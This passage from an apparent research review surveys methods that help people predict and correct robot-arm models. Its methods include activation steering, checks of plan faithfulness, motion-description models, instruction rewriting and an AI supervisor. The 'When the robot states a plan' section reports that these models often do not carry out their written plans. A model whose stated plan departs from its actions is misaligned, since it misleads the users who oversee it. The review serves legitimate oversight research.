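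They tested π0.5 with 100 attempts per method in simulation and 50 per method for each task on a real arm:

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | With a prompt | With adjusted activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Hold a mug of coffee by its handle (real arm) | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender (real arm) | 52% | 40% | 100% |
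| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven (real arm) | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The adjustments slowed the model by only about 1%. They worked better than prompts on every task, but the arm still held a quarter of the mugs by the rim, with a finger in the coffee. Even with 50 successes out of 50, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The researchers fitted the readouts to 50 attempts by the unmodified model at the same task, so a designer would need labelled examples for each new preference.

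In simulation, the method also kept the hand's lift below 10 centimetres or above 20 much more often than prompts did, but so did limiting the commands after they left the model. For height, a limit outside the network is easier to understand and doesn't depend on a readout being right. Adjusting activations is more useful for choices that are hard to express as a limit on motion, such as which part of the mug to hold. An older technique, which overwrites activations linked to properties such as speed and direction, was less dependable. It achieved 94% on the bowls but only 3% on the wine bottle, where the unmodified model did far better.

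A designer could turn such features into settings, for example a button for "hold mugs by the handle". The user would choose the setting before the reach, so they wouldn't need to react during it. This would make one aspect of the motion more predictable, but it wouldn't help someone whose arm is already heading for the wrong cup.

### When the robot states a plan

Some VLAs write a short plan before they move. A user who sees "pick up the left cup" on the screen can object before the arm gets close, provided the motion follows the plan. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls any mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome a faithfulness gap, and reports that most task failures happen because the model doesn't carry out its plan. A correct plan on the screen could therefore make a user less watchful just before the arm makes a mistake.

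*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that a match between a model's plan and its motion is necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning. It also checks whether the plan fits what the cameras show and whether each step follows from the last. For example, a model might mistake the sugar bowl for a cup, write "pick up the cup" and reach for the bowl. The motion would match the plan as the model interprets it, but the user would expect the robot to reach for the cup.

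A plan may also have no effect on the motion. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes two tests for models that plan a series of points for the hand to pass through. One moves a planned point and compares the resulting change in motion with the change from drawing new noise. The other erases the plan and measures how much the success rate falls. If moving the point from the left cup to the right one changes the motion no more than new noise does, the plan has little effect. It might still match the motion on familiar tasks, where a user could rely on it, but nothing would ensure that the two matched in a new situation.

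A separate program can instead predict what the next motion will do. In *Describe-Then-Act*, Pappa, Romani and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called DILLO to do this from a policy's activations and planned action chunk, without camera images. A larger model with access to the simulator wrote the correct descriptions used in training. DILLO produces a sentence such as "The gripper goes left and forward, starting to approach the ball", followed by a verdict on whether the motion advances the task.

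The verdicts were right 91.4% of the time. When the robot used them to choose among five proposed chunks, success rose by 9.3 percentage points on average in simulation. But the verdicts are based on the robot's own goal, so if it is aiming for the wrong cup, smooth progress towards that cup would count as good.

Some models generate a predicted video of what will happen. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested whether adding such videos to the current scene and the planned actions makes it easier to spot an error in advance. It found no measurable benefit, but it used two AI models in place of the planned human viewers, and their labels proved unreliable. Whether the videos would help a person is therefore still unknown.

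### Changing the words before taking the controls

If the arm responds badly to one wording of a request, another wording may work without anyone touching the joystick. Watts and Cui had a language model study thousands of scored instructions and write 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Another model then uses the rules to rewrite each new request once, before the robot moves. They tested this on 363 different requests from people aged 11 to 85, who had watched a video of each task and described it in their own words. On tasks that weren't used to write the rules, π0's success rate rose from 23% to about 28% with the rules.

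That gain is modest, but better wording could achieve more. When Watts and Cui searched for the best wording for each task, the gap between tasks with familiar and unfamiliar object names shrank from 21 percentage points to three. A user who sees the arm fail at something new therefore can't tell whether it lacks the skill or would succeed with different wording.

Shen and colleagues had a large AI model, GPT-6 Astra, supervise Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in 200 simulated kitchen scenes. The supervisor normally checked the robot's progress after every eight seconds of simulated motion. If the robot stalled or went for the wrong object, the supervisor first gave it a more specific instruction. The supervisor could take over the arm for a limited time after two failed physical attempts, or sooner if the robot grasped the wrong object.

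Success rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. The supervised robot completed 37 scenes that it had failed alone, but failed 11 that it had completed alone:

| Strongest intervention | Scenes gained | Scenes lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Rewording | 12 | 2 |
| Takeover | 15 | 9 |

In one scene that improved, the robot had touched a tap and withdrawn without turning it on. The instruction "Turn on the sink faucet" got the water running. In another scene, the robot had to put a peeler on a chopping board but picked up a knife. When the supervisor asked for the green-handled peeler, the robot still delivered the knife, and only a takeover corrected it. The takeovers came after harder problems, so the table doesn't show that they are riskier than rewording. But rewording still uses the model's motor skill, and there is little to lose when the arm has only stalled, so it makes sense to try it first.

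A person could follow the same sequence, but this study tested an AI supervisor. The study measured the length of each attempt in control steps, so it doesn't show how long a real arm would have to wait for the supervisor's answer.

### What a user can act on within a second

Most of these methods are too slow for a three-second reach. Watts and Cui's rewriting takes about 3.5 to 20 seconds before the robot starts to move, depending on the language model. Checks eight seconds apart could miss the whole reach. DILLO needs only 0.26 seconds for a full round of checking and correction, but a user who reads four words a second would need almost three seconds to read its example sentence. By then the arm would have moved on to later chunks. The verdict alone is much quicker to convey, for instance as a vibration.

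A failure alarm has the same advantage. VLA-TuG is fast enough, adding only about 0.1 milliseconds to each model call, but it isn't accurate enough on unseen tasks. A designer could also draw the path in the current action chunk, as Brooks and Szafir did with ghost grippers. The model has already computed that path, so the user could see the next half-second or so of motion without reading anything.

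Engineers have more time, so they can use slower methods. Grant and colleagues' insertions need recordings from an earlier run, but they can reveal which part of a network holds the path and which part selects the goal. Rogers and colleagues found one feature that was strongest when the gripper hovered motionless near its target. Of the 30 attempts in which it was most active, 29 failed. An engineer could respond by collecting more demonstrations of that grasp, whereas the arm's user would not need the feature to see the gripper hovering.

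Only some of this research involved people, and none of them shared control with a VLA. Sheidlower and colleagues' participants judged videos or watched a robot they did not control, and Watts and Cui's respondents only supplied wording. The experiments on alarms, adjusted activations and supervised rewording measured what robots and programs did, while Pappa and colleagues set out to test whether DILLO's descriptions were accurate and whether its verdicts raised success. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people had to predict a robot's actions in situations they hadn't seen. But that robot moved around a small grid and had at most six actions, so the study can't show whether similar teaching would help someone predict an arm that computes its motion from camera images.
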